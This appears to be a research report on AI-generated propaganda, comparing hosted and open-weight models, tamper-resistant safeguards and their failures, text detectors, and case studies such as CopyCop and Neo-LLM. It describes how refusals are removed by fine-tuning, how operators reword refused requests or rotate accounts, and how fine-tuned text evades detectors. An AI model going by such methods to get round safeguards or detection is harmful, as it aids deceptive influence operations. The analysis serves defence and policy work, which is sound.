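| Refusal training | Holds against most customers, though some get round it with prompts | Anyone can remove it |
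| Filters on requests and replies | The provider runs them for everyone | The user decides whether to run them |
| Screening of fine-tuning data | The provider inspects what customers upload | Nobody inspects it |
| Usage logs | The provider can search them for suspicious patterns | Only whoever runs the copy has any |
| Account bans | Delay an operator, who may open a new account or change models | There is no account to ban |
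| Watermarks | The provider can mark every reply | The user can leave the mark out or erase it |
| Later corrections | Reach every customer at once | Reach only people who install them |

A modest amount of further training can remove the refusals from an open-weight model. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, so many who want such a model don't need to do the training themselves. A developer can publish a separate filter alongside the weights, which helps a business that wants to prevent harmful output from its own chatbot, but a propagandist won't run it.

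Hosted fine-tuning services can be misused too. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) notes that people can craft harmful training data that passes the services' screening. Text that is merely slanted, such as the accurate but selective reports of burglaries by immigrants, presumably gets through more easily. But the provider still has the uploaded file and a record of what the tuned model wrote, so it can investigate later.

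The difference between hosted and downloaded models is clearest when a developer needs to correct one. In April 2025 outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's hosted models, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone, which it has no way to do for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text. In one common design, the program that picks each token secretly divides the vocabulary in half and slightly favours one half. People who don't know the division use the favoured half about 50 percent of the time. If the watermarked model uses it 70 percent of the time, a 200-token passage will contain about 140 favoured tokens instead of 100, a difference that would almost never occur by chance. Anyone who knows the division can count the favoured tokens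 and recognise the model's text.

This pattern comes from the program that picks the tokens rather than from the weights, so someone with a downloaded copy can use another program. Researchers have tried to build watermarks into the weights instead. *Open Technical Problems* reports that current watermarks can become undetectable after fine-tuning, or after quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely so the model fits on a smaller computer. People do both for ordinary reasons, so a watermark may disappear even when nobody is trying to remove it.

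Some methods can identify which published model a fine-tuned one was built from, but most need the weights of both models. A covert operator won't publish the fine-tuned weights, so investigators usually have to start from the text the operator publishes, as they did with the pro-Russian network CopyCop.

### Training a safeguard to survive retraining

Because refusals are so easy to remove, some researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive retraining. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers that the next layer works from. In *Representation Noising* (2024), Rosati, Wehner and colleagues argue that ordinary safety training leaves these numbers largely unchanged for harmful text. The model learns to avoid writing such text but keeps what it needs to write it, so a little retraining brings the behaviour back.

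They tried to destroy the information itself. Their method, RepNoise, trains the model to lower

*loss on harmless text + α × (distance between harmful text's internal activity and random noise) − β × (loss on harmful text)*

where α and β set how much each part counts. Lowering the loss on harmless text keeps the model useful. The noise term makes the internal activity for harmful text look random, which leaves later layers little to work from, and the subtracted term makes the model worse at predicting harmful text. Without the noise term, most of the change occurred in the last few layers, and retraining easily reversed it.

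Rosati and colleagues then attacked their protected model by retraining it on 10,000 harmful questions and answers. It scored 0.12 or 0.13 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, while an ordinary Llama 2 chat model retrained the same way scored 0.72 to 0.74. They also retrained both models on highly toxic text, which is closer to hateful propaganda. In the strongest version of this test, the protected model scored 0.07 for toxicity and the ordinary one 0.71. The protection hardly changed the model's general ability.

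Rosati and colleagues acknowledged that stronger attacks still succeeded. Protecting a model against training on harmful questions didn't protect it against training on toxic text. A developer would therefore have to predict fairly precisely what an attacker will train on.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, took a different approach and simulated attacks during training. Their method, TAR, starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and repeats a cycle hundreds of times:

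1. Retrain a copy of the model for a few dozen steps, as an attacker would. (A step is one small adjustment of the weights.)
2. Measure how much of the forbidden ability has come back.
3. Adjust the original model so that such an attack would recover less, while penalising any loss of ordinary ability.

When the researchers tried to maximize the attacker's loss, the model learned to make the loss rise sharply at the start of the attack, but it soon fell again. Maximizing the attacked model's uncertainty about the next token worked better, and eventually blocked the simulated attackers throughout the attack.

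Tamirisa and colleagues mainly tested knowledge related to weapons. An unprotected model answered 70.5 percent of their biosecurity questions correctly, where guessing would score 25 percent. Earlier methods of removing the knowledge cut the score to between 30 and 50 percent, but retraining brought it back above 60 percent. With TAR, the score rose only from 28.1 to 35.2 percent, averaged over 26 attacks. TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score by about 11 percentage points.

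TAR was much less successful at protecting refusals, which matter more for propaganda. After retraining, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9 percent of the time with the TAR model and 72.5 percent with an ordinary one. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### What outside testers found

Qi, Wei and colleagues at Princeton and Google repeated both teams' own attacks on the protected models the teams had published. Their paper, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), reports that neither safeguard held up. The original RepNoise tests had presented the training examples in the same order every time. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times. In two of the three versions of the attack, the worst run left the protected model about as harmful as the unprotected one. With TAR, the worst run of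 each attack raised the biosecurity score above 60 percent.

The results the first teams reported fell within the range of these five runs, so they were real outcomes. But an attacker can try repeatedly and keep the best result. If an attack works one time in five, ten attempts have an 89 percent chance of at least one success. A developer therefore learns little about security from a safeguard's average performance.

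Qi and colleagues also found that TAR worked partly by making retraining unstable at the start, much like the version Tamirisa and colleagues had abandoned. An attacker who got past that stage could recover the knowledge.

The side effects were also worse than the original tests had suggested. The TAR model often gave nonsensical answers to innocent questions about biology, such as what microbiology is. Its score on school mathematics problems fell from 74.4 to 4.8 percent, and it complied with more harmful requests on other subjects than the original model did.

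*Open Technical Problems* later found the same pattern more widely. It notes that inventors of safeguards often report that their methods resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but that the best safeguards in outside tests have lasted only several hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter withstood thousands of steps, but even that much training may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so it isn't clear that any of these safeguards would stop a determined person.

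In TamperBench, the broadest comparison so far, Hossain and colleagues subjected 21 open-weight models, including five with added protection, to nine kinds of tampering. They scored each altered model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests. To rule out attacks that merely wrecked the model, they counted only versions that kept at least 90 percent of the original model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. All 21 models scored above 0.74 after at least one attack.

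Hossain and colleagues then applied seven published safeguards to three models. No safeguard withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful. TAR did slightly better than most, lowering the average score after malicious attacks on one Llama model from 0.85 to 0.79, but it made no difference to the other two models. Most models in the study had 8 billion weights or fewer, though two larger ones they tested briefly were about as easy to alter.

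Some safeguards did help against a much weaker attack, a short round of training in which only 2 percent of the examples were harmful. After careful adjustment, a method called Booster reduced the resulting score on one model from 0.56 to 0.07. This could help a company that hosts fine-tuning and already screens out most harmful examples. It could also help honest users, because Hossain and colleagues found that even training on harmless data can weaken refusals. It would do little against a propagandist with a private copy, who can choose all the training data.

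Researchers are still looking for better methods and tests. *TamperTest* measures a model's safety and ability throughout retraining instead of only before and after, so testers can see how quickly a safeguard fails. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) shifts the focus from protecting refusals to whether a developer can stop a released model from learning a particular ability from new data while the model otherwise works normally.

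Developers don't seem to have adopted these methods widely. *Open Technical Problems* reports that the documentation for ten of the most downloaded language models released in 2025 never mentions tamper-resistant training. Some developers may have used such methods without reporting it, but the test results gave them little reason to use them. *Beyond the Binary* describes safeguards inside open-weight models as still "early-stage and technically demanding".

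Propaganda is especially hard to safeguard against. A developer can list the subjects involved in making a biological weapon, and few customers need them. But many customers want to train an open-weight model on their own speeches or newsletters so that it writes in their voice, and propagandists train models the same way. A safeguard would have to allow training on a political party's press releases and block training on a conspiracy forum's posts, although both teach the model to argue consistently for one side. Neither Rosati's team nor Tamirisa's tried to make that distinction.

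### Grover, a generator built to catch its own text

If developers can't stop a private copy from writing propaganda, platforms can try to recognise the text when it appears. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, built a fake-news generator partly to learn how to detect such text. They trained the model, Grover, on 120 gigabytes of articles from 5,000 news sites. They divided each article into its website, date, authors, headline and body, and Grover learned to write any missing part from the others. Given the name of a respected newspaper and a headline linking vaccines to autism, Grover would write the article in roughly that paper's style and then invent an author.

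The researchers paid people to rate four kinds of article: real news, Grover's versions of the same stories, articles from known propaganda websites, and Grover's versions of those. They used 100 articles of each kind, with three raters for each article. The raters scored real news higher than Grover's news, but they gave Grover's propaganda 2.42 out of 3 for trustworthiness, compared with 2.19 for the human-written originals.

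That result is easy to overstate because the raters judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, which the researchers say emphasises style. They didn't report whether they believed the articles. Grover had learned from news sites, so it probably replaced some of the propagandists' ranting with the tone of a newspaper. Its versions also matched their headlines slightly less well than the originals did.

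Zellers and colleagues also turned Grover into a detector. They trained it on 5,000 articles by Grover and 5,000 by people, then tested it on new articles, half of them machine-written. It classified 92 percent correctly, compared with 73 percent for the best other detectors. Grover's accuracy fell to about 80 percent or lower when the generator was larger than the detector.

Grover probably recognised its own text because of how it picked tokens. Text generators usually exclude the least likely tokens, since a very odd choice can make a sentence incoherent. Suppose a generator keeps only the most likely tokens that together account for 96 percent of the probability. People sometimes use unlikely words, and if their writing follows the model's probabilities, about one token in 25 will come from the excluded 4 percent. The chance that a 500-token article by a person contains no such token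 is then 0.96⁵⁰⁰, or about one in 700 million. An article without any is therefore almost certainly machine-written, but detecting this requires working out which tokens the generator would have excluded, which another copy of Grover can do better than any other model.

If the generator is allowed to sample unlikely tokens, its text drifts further from human writing as the article gets longer, and a detector can pick up on that drift instead.

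Zellers and colleagues concluded that keeping generators private would leave the public with little defence. They estimated that training the largest Grover model cost about $25,000 and collecting the articles another $10,000, so a propagandist could afford to build a similar one. They gave the model to researchers and planned a public release.

Their argument for release is stronger if Grover can also detect text from other models. It recognised news articles from the ordinary full-size GPT-2 with 96 percent accuracy. But when Newhouse, Blazakis and McGuffie at Middlebury tested it on versions of GPT-2 they had fine-tuned to produce extremist text, its detection rate fell sharply. This makes sense if detectors depend on the generator's probabilities, because fine-tuning changes those probabilities and the detector then checks for missing tokens in the wrong places. Manifestos also don't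 resemble the news articles Grover was trained on.

Publishing a generator therefore helps defenders most against people who use it unchanged. Defenders lose much of that help when a propagandist fine-tunes the generator, even though the propagandist keeps most of the benefit of the release.

### Detecting posts from fine-tuned models

Newer models and shorter texts make detection even harder. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko of Canada's National Research Council studied astroturfing, which means faking widespread public support. Astroturfing misleads readers about how many people wrote the posts, even if the posts' claims are true.

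Dawkins and colleagues generated about 505,000 posts on 11 contested topics, including abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine. They used two GPT-4o models and two Llama models, along with versions of each that they had fine-tuned on ordinary tweets. The fine-tuning cost between 3 cents and $26 per model. Posts from the untuned models were recognizable because they were long and full of emojis and hashtags. Posts from the fine-tuned versions were close to human tweets on almost every feature the researchers measured.

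The table shows how often different judges correctly told GPT-4o's posts from human ones. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Judge | Ordinary GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on posts from the same model | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

The 71.6 percent is a best case, because a defender would rarely have thousands of labelled posts from an operator's private model. Dawkins and colleagues also tried training detectors on posts from closely related models. For one small Llama model, accuracy fell from 86.4 to 78.2 percent when the detector's examples came from a version that differed only in being trained on more tweets from the same collection. A platform would usually know much less about an operator's model than this test assumed.

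Machine-written text is harder to detect in short posts. A 500-token article by a person will almost certainly contain some of the unlikely tokens that a generator excludes. A 30-token post by a person has a 29 percent chance of containing none (0.96³⁰), so their absence is only weak evidence that a machine wrote the post.

The study covered only English posts in the style of X, formerly Twitter, and longer posts on other platforms may be easier to detect. But the researchers only tried to make the posts sound natural, as any sensible operator would, and made no special effort to evade detection.

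Hosting still helps here. Dawkins and colleagues tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, so OpenAI could in principle check its own records for the model's posts. For posts from the Llama models, a platform would have only the text and whatever it knew about the accounts.

### How a weak detector can expose a network

A detector too inaccurate to be much use on a single post can still help when applied to a thousand. The Middlebury researchers thought that even low accuracy could give experts reasonable grounds to suspect that someone was posting synthetic text.

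Suppose a detector flags only 2 percent of machine-written posts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of human-written ones (both rates are invented). If 1,000 of 100,000 posts on a platform are machine-written, the detector flags about 20 of them, along with about 99 of the 99,000 written by people. About five in six flagged posts are then human-written, so the platform can't fairly remove a post because it was flagged.

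Suppose a moderator suspects 50 accounts that repeat the same arguments and have published 1,000 posts between them. The detector should flag about 20 of the posts if a model wrote them all, and about one if people did. The moderator could investigate any group of this size with eight or more flags. That rule would catch about 99.9 percent of machine-run groups and wrongly pick out about one human group in 100,000.

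Chance matters less in a larger sample, even though the detector is no better. For the same reason, the method works poorly on small operations. A machine-run group with only 50 posts has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one flag, compared with 5 percent for a human group.

These calculations also assume that the detector's mistakes are independent, which may be the weakest part of the argument. Dawkins and colleagues warn that detectors can wrongly flag some groups more often than others. People who aren't fluent in a language may also use a chatbot to help them write. An association of recent immigrants campaigning on housing could easily collect 20 flags without deceiving anyone. A high count therefore justifies investigating a group, but not banning it.

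The moderator also has to decide which accounts belong together before counting anything. To do this, Dawkins and colleagues recommend combining text detection with usernames, profile photos, posting frequency and signs of coordination. Such clues can be more revealing than the text itself, as they were with Kilcher's bots on 4chan. Open weights don't help an operator hide these clues, though a careful operator can use more accounts and post less often from each.

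Researchers have begun to build this kind of grouping into detection systems. In November 2026 Grimme, a researcher at the University of Münster, published *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, which describes a way to detect small campaigns instead of judging messages separately. Grimme mixed GPT-written messages into real social media data and compared several detectors. The best was based on RoBERTa, the model Feng and colleagues used in their experiments on partisan text. The system then combined its classifications by user, period and topic, so that a burst of suspicious messages about one subject would stand out even if many classifications were wrong. It recovered clear patterns from the artificial campaigns.

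Grimme also applied the system to posts about the 2024 US presidential election and found growing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity. That finding is harder to check, because nobody has a reliable list of which election posts a machine wrote. Some of the growth may come from real supporters who coordinate with each other or write their posts with chatbots.

Combining results from many posts can make up for a weak detector, but not for one that flags human and machine posts equally often. In Dawkins and colleagues' study, GPTZero flagged posts from fine-tuned models about as often as human posts, so combining its results on a thousand of them would reveal almost nothing about whether a machine wrote them. A platform would then have to rely on how the accounts behave.

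## Which models propagandists use

The behaviour of accounts can expose a campaign, but it rarely reveals which language model wrote the posts. Investigators usually learn that from a provider's records or an operator's mistakes. CopyCop, a pro-Russian network of fake news websites that researchers also call Storm-1516, is the best-documented example of propagandists running a model themselves, because its operators have made many mistakes.

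### CopyCop's websites and servers

The cybersecurity company Recorded Future had found 12 CopyCop websites when it first described the network in 2024, according to Indicator. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) reports that the network created over 300 between January and September 2025. Most targeted readers in France, Germany or the United States. A few posed as a fact-checking organisation and published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, languages the network had not used before.

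Recorded Future thinks John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the sites. It believes he has support from Russian military intelligence and from a Moscow institute called the Center for Geopolitical Expertise. Russian military intelligence reportedly helped pay for his AI servers.

Most articles on the sites are real news stories, including entertainment and lifestyle pieces, that a language model has rewritten to make the sites look like working newspapers. The operators place invented "investigations" among them, often with forged documents or fake video interviews, and friendly influencers then share these investigations. People at the Moscow institute, or Dougan himself, probably prepare most of the invented stories. Of 35 American-themed sites that Recorded Future found in April 2025, 29 had published only rewritten news.

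CopyCop's operators use a language model mainly to create a believable setting for lies that people make up. This task is easy for a language model, and they seem to have used a fairly weak one.

Several clues suggest that Dougan runs his own models. In February 2025 one site published an article that still contained a line of model output giving the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2023. A login page for software for chatting with privately run models appeared at a web address tied to Dougan. In a June interview with French media, he claimed to use such models instead of commercial services, and the footage showed a program that starts a model on a local machine.

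Together, these clues are good evidence of private servers but weaker evidence of which model was used. Recorded Future named two uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3, each with 8 billion weights, as the most likely candidates, partly because Dougan had mentioned an uncensored Llama and partly because they were the most popular versions available. The underlying model's training data ended in March 2023, not January, although models often get this date wrong.

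A model of that size can run on a good home computer, but it makes more mistakes than a large model. Some of CopyCop's articles contain generated text requesting clearer instructions, or failed attempts to produce the format the website needed. Recorded Future suspects that removing the model's refusals made it worse at following instructions.

After Ukrainian drones struck Russian airbases in June 2025, two of the sites ran an exclusive about a supposedly leaked NATO report that predicted massive Russian retaliation. One version ended with the model's note that its rewrite aimed to be clear and concise, so evidently nobody had read the article to the end before publishing it. The operators avoided a provider's monitoring by running a small model privately, but they also left evidence of its use on public websites that a better model or an editor would probably have kept out.

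### The checklist in a French article

Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, studied the French part of the CopyCop network. They collected 2,646 articles that 84 sites published between December 2024 and December 2025, and 2,385 articles from a mainstream French newspaper group. They then used a language model to search the CopyCop articles for instructions and comments that the operators had failed to delete.

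The search flagged 238 articles, about 9 percent of the total, on 50 of the 84 sites. Of these, 115 contained the model's comments on its task, such as a note that the original article didn't mention President Macron. Another 81, most of them on one site, contained its claim to be, for example, an expert with 30 years' experience. The other 42 contained stray English.

These counts are approximate because the researchers didn't check the search against human judgements. Some of the English may not come from a model. An invitation to subscribe by email, for example, could be part of a website's newsletter form. The comments about the task are much better evidence that a model wrote the text, since a human journalist would have no reason to write them.

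One article contained a complete checklist, in which the model reported whether it had followed each of ten instructions:

| Purpose | What the operators had told the model to do |
|---|---|
| Reuse a real article | Extract its text; rewrite it in French; change the wording but keep the substance and the people |
| Hide where it came from | Remove every mention of other media |
| Add a slant | Condemn Macron, President Zelensky and Ukraine's military leadership; dwell on France's economic problems if the article mentions them; speak well of Putin |
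| Limit invention | Leave out anyone the original didn't mention |

The model marked the instruction about the economy as not applicable because the original article hadn't mentioned the French economy. It then reported that it had added some economic criticism anyway.

A single checklist doesn't prove that the operators used the same instructions everywhere, but other features of the articles are consistent with those instructions. On average, 11 percent of the sentences in a CopyCop article contained quotations, compared with 32 percent in the newspaper group's articles. One might expect this difference if the model had removed references to other outlets. CopyCop's language was also vaguer and more opinionated. Almost 10 percent of its articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5 percent of the newspaper group's.

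Human propagandists might differ from newspaper journalists in some of the same ways. Icard and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison mixes the effect of machine writing with the effects of propaganda and different publishers.

### Which model wrote the articles

Icard and colleagues also tested Recorded Future's claim about Llama 3. They relied on an earlier finding that language models, when asked to rewrite a text, usually change machine-written text less than human writing. They measured how much survived with

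*similarity = 1 − (single-character edits between original and rewrite) / (length of the longer text)*

The researchers asked seven models to rewrite articles, wording the request seven different ways for each model. If Llama 3 wrote CopyCop's articles, it should change them less than it changes articles from the newspaper group. A rewrite that differs from a 2,000-character original by 600 edits, and is no longer than the original, has a similarity of 0.70.

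| Rewriting model | Did it change CopyCop's articles less? |
|---|---|
| Three Llama 3 models | Yes |
| Mistral, and another model built on it | Yes, with the largest difference for Mistral |
| Qwen2 | No clear difference |
| Gemma 2 | No, it changed them more |

The Llama results agree with Recorded Future's judgement, but Mistral, an open-weight model from the French company of the same name, fits the evidence better. Icard and colleagues conclude that the operators may have used models from both families. They also suggest that Llama 3 and Mistral may share some features of style, in which case this test can't tell them apart.

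The result is weak evidence for any particular model. Researchers designed the method to tell machine writing from human writing, so a positive result mostly shows that a machine wrote the articles. The difference between the two collections also accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in scores. The test can rank only the models it includes. These seven date from 2023 and 2024, and each took about 95 hours of processor time, so the researchers couldn't try every plausible candidate. An operation that published for a year may well have changed models during that time.

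### Whether CopyCop trained a model on propaganda

At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained that "there are no very good models for AI to amplify Russian news". He blamed Western bias and called for training models from the Russian perspective. He also said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune Western models on.

Recorded Future's report documents this request but doesn't establish that TASS supplied the articles or that anyone trained a model on them. The company's later post, *Inside the CopyCop Playbook*, describes the models as "fine-tuned on Russian state media sources" but adds no evidence. The post summarises the report for a wider audience, and its writer may have presented a plan as something already done.

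Dougan's complaint suggests that in January 2025 he didn't yet have a pro-Russian model he was happy with. Recorded Future's two candidates are also ready-made models that anyone can download, and their makers removed the refusals with general use in mind.

The checklist is also some evidence against fine-tuning. If a model already wrote like TASS, its operator would have less need to tell it to praise Putin and condemn Zelensky. But an operator might use both fine-tuning and a checklist, and a model trained on TASS might still need an instruction to attack Macron in a story about something else. If operators with a fine-tuned model would write such a checklist half the time, and operators without one would write it 90 percent of the time, an initial 50 percent probability of fine-tuning should fall to 36 percent, because 50/(50 + 90) = 0.36.

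Researchers could test the question more directly by fine-tuning a copy of Llama 3 on TASS articles and checking whether it changes CopyCop's articles less than an ordinary copy does. They could also trace CopyCop's articles to their source stories and look for stock TASS phrases that appear in neither the source story nor the known instructions.

The evidence so far suggests that CopyCop's operators downloaded an uncensored model and told it what slant to use, rather than training a model on propaganda. McGuffie and Newhouse's work on GPT-3 had already shown that prompting could be enough. If CopyCop did work this way, a safeguard that blocked only training on propaganda would not have hindered it, but one that kept a model's refusals in place might have.

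### Neo-LLM and Enoch

Mike Adams, the Texan founder of Natural News, a website that publishes conspiracy theories and false health claims, reportedly did what Dougan had only talked about. Respectful Insolence's *A quack is launching his own AI chatbot in 2024* (2023) quotes an announcement that Adams would release a free language model covering natural health, nutrition and alternative medicine by the end of March 2024. People would be able to download it and use it offline, which the announcement presented as protection against control by technology companies, governments and drug companies.

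Adams called the model Neo-LLM. Its training texts included more than 100,000 articles from Natural News. The Australian news site Crikey reported on the model in June 2025, and Tangermann's *Conspiracy Theorists Are Creating Special AIs to Agree With Their Bizarre Delusions* summarises the report. Nobody outside the project seems to know how many people downloaded the model, though promotional videos drew tens of thousands of views. According to Greece Fact Check, users share it on the video site Rumble and on fringe platforms, and use it to help write anti-vaccine petitions.

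Accounts of the training rely heavily on Adams's own statements. VICE's *AI Chatbots Are Being Programmed to Spread Conspiracy Theories* quotes his boast that Neo-LLM is the world's largest curated collection of material that search engines and other models usually censor or lack. Greece Fact Check says his supporters trained the model, whereas Adams described the training as his own organisation's project. Independent tests of the model's quality are hard to find.

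Adams's company Brighteon also offers a free chatbot on its website called Enoch, which it advertised as the only AI engine trained on reality. In one advertisement, the user asked Enoch to explain in detail why climate change is a hoax, and it complied. This shows very little about Enoch's training, because the question assumed the conclusion and almost any uncensored model would have done the same. A more informative test would be to ask what has caused the warming since 1950 and then dispute the answer.

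Anyone who has downloaded Neo-LLM could ask it neutral health questions, then ask its base model the same questions with a prompt to answer as a Natural News writer would. If the answers hardly differed, the fine-tuning would have added little except convenience.

Adams has a better reason than CopyCop to fine-tune. CopyCop's operators write every prompt, so they can ask for the slant each time. Adams gives his model to strangers, who ask their own questions, sometimes argue with the answers and may never tell the model to slant them. Training puts the viewpoint into the weights, and Slocum and colleagues found that trained models are more likely than prompted ones to stick to false claims when challenged.

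Adams promotes Neo-LLM openly, under his own name, mostly to people who already distrust doctors and the news. If he believes what it says about vaccines, it spreads misinformation rather than disinformation, but its advice is equally risky for parents who rely on it.

### Propagandists who use hosted models

Many propagandists still use hosted models, even though the provider can read what they write. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including nine influence operations that used its model Claude.

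| Operator, according to Anthropic | Main uses of Claude |
|---|---|
| A Russian media coordinator in the Central African Republic | Radio and social media content, staff contracts, forged government documents |
| A French advertising agency | Articles for about 70 fake news sites |
| A technology company in Istanbul | Software for targeting Malaysian voters and running about 1,000 fake accounts |
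| Four people producing content for Russian state media | Articles, headlines and broadcast scripts |
| People working for three Iranian state institutions | Campaign plans, manuals, content under false identities |
| One person in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented stories |
| Members of an exiled Iranian opposition movement | Impersonating a real activist in live conversations |
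| One person in Kenya | Batches of 50 posts that imitated ordinary citizens |
| A person with links to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Managing about 300 fake influencer accounts, writing testimony for the UN |

The French agency worked much as CopyCop does. It took real news stories, had the model rewrite them with a political slant, and published them under the names of invented reporters. It produced at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and changed the slant to suit whoever was apparently paying. So people can run a CopyCop-style network without open weights.

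The agency's work ended when Anthropic connected the 70 sites to one account and banned it, before the network had built a real audience. The main difference is that Dougan runs his model on his own server, so nobody can ban him from using it. His websites are easier to attack than the model, though, and Icard and colleagues report that all the French sites they studied have shut down.

Claude's refusals did not hinder these operators much. When Claude refused to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants, an accusation that could have led security forces to act against them, the coordinator switched to stories based on anonymous sources. The Istanbul company reworded requests that Claude declined. The person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts. Much of the other work, such as translating, shortening and formatting articles, looked like ordinary newsroom work.

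OpenAI's reports describe operations in which AI played a smaller part. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) covers the International Burke Institute, a supposed group of experts in Israel with an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. Users in Russia used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the institute. But OpenAI's models didn't write the articles on the institute's website, and 34 of the 36 that OpenAI sampled were copies of other people's work.

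*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) summarises OpenAI's October report on two more operations. Russian operators had set up a fake research centre in Latin America and hired local people, who apparently did honest research without knowing whom they worked for. The operators used ChatGPT to forge "leaks" and write scripts for fake audio recordings. The Iranian operators posed as seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen real publications, using ChatGPT to polish the articles and write to editors.

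Goldstein and colleagues expected language models to reduce propagandists' need to copy text or hire unsuspecting writers, but these Russian operators had a language model and still did both. Real scholarship and employees presumably made the operators' institutions more convincing than generated articles would have.

Propagandists use hosted models, even though the services keep records, because these models are better and need no special hardware, and a banned user can often open another account. Some operators also seem careless about what they reveal. The Iranian operators used virtual private networks to hide their locations from Anthropic, but told Claude which institutions they worked for.

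### Chinese models

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) contains the best evidence that propagandists use Chinese open-weight models. It describes a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked in mid-October 2025 for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

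The user had ChatGPT edit other status reports. These reports described covert operations with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and mentioned AI models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, running on the operators' own machines. OpenAI found hashtags and cartoons online that matched the reported campaign against Takaichi, but neither appeared to come from OpenAI's models.

The case shows that a refusal achieves little when an operator has other ways to do the work. It doesn't show that the operator used DeepSeek or Qwen for the planning instead, because an organisation with hundreds of staff could have written the plan itself. The user may also have exaggerated to impress superiors. OpenAI gives no evidence that anyone had fine-tuned the Chinese models, and doesn't say how much of the operation's text those models generated.

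Chinese operators use American models even though good Chinese ones are available. OpenAI banned two groups of accounts, probably from China, that had used ChatGPT for apparent covert campaigns about American technology policy. One group wrote comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already reported that more of the people the company banned seemed to use several models. A count that assigns each operation to a single model will therefore often be wrong.

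### Why hosted models dominate the record

In most of these cases the propagandists used hosted models, but that may be because the people who publish such cases are far more likely to notice a hosted model than a downloaded one.

Anthropic can see an influence operation while its operators are planning it and writing the material, and it can trace later requests to the same account, but nobody can monitor a private server this way. Investigators learned about Dougan's models and the Chinese models because their operators were careless. Dougan talked about his models to others, and his websites published the model's remarks, which is how Recorded Future learned about them. OpenAI learned about the Chinese models because somebody pasted internal reports into ChatGPT.

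The size of this bias matters a great deal. Suppose the public record contained 20 operations that used hosted models and 2 that used downloaded ones (both numbers are invented). If hosted operations are *k* times as likely to come to light, then

*true share using downloaded models = 2k / (20 + 2k)*

| How much likelier a hosted operation is to come to light | True share using downloaded models |
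|---|---|
| Equally likely | 9% |
| 3 times as likely | 23% |
| 10 times as likely | 50% |
| 30 times as likely | 75% |

Nobody knows *k*, so the same record could mean that downloaded models are rare or that most propagandists use them.

The downloaded models that investigators discover are probably also unrepresentative. Small models with damaged instruction-following leave more stray remarks than good ones, so investigators are most likely to catch operators who use the worst models and have no editor. Even within CopyCop's French network, the search found no leaked text on 34 of the 84 sites. If each of those 34 sites had been a separate operation, the search would have found no such evidence of any of them. As Icard and colleagues point out, the absence of leaked instructions doesn't show that a person wrote the text.

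Providers' reports aren't a random sample of hosted misuse either. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, and no provider can publish cases it fails to detect. An operator who uses a hosted service that never reports misuse may be as invisible as one with a private server. OpenAI and Anthropic also have a commercial interest in showing that they police their models, since they sell mainly hosted ones, and Recorded Future sells intelligence about threats. All of this affects which findings reach the public, though it doesn't make them false.

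Commentary can then repeat the same bias. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026), a review of how AI is changing influence operations, opens with the Iranian and Russian propagandists who used Claude. They are good examples, and DiResta could cite them because Anthropic could see them.

### How to get a better count

Investigators could reduce the bias by starting from campaigns instead of models. Social media platforms find many campaigns through account behaviour, and outside researchers find others through website registrations. Neither method depends much on which model wrote the text. Every major provider would then search its records for the posts and articles published by a sample of these campaigns.

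If the sample contained 100 campaigns and the providers found matching text for 40, of which they had already caught 10 on their own, that would suggest providers normally catch about a quarter of the campaigns that use their models. The other 60 would include campaigns that used downloaded models, human writers or providers that didn't take part, as well as some whose operators had reworded the output enough to avoid a match.

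To determine which models were used for those 60, researchers would need better ways to identify a model from its text. They could measure the reliability of a method such as the rewriting test by trying it on articles from many known models, including recent Chinese ones and copies fine-tuned on propaganda. Companies that rent out access to open-weight models could help by publishing misuse reports like OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

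Parts of this system already exist. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI tipped it off about a user who kept returning to OpenAI's service, and found the one in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside investigators. OpenAI already reports when material from a campaign doesn't seem to come from its models. But searching old conversations for matches would require providers to keep them longer, which would reduce other users' privacy.

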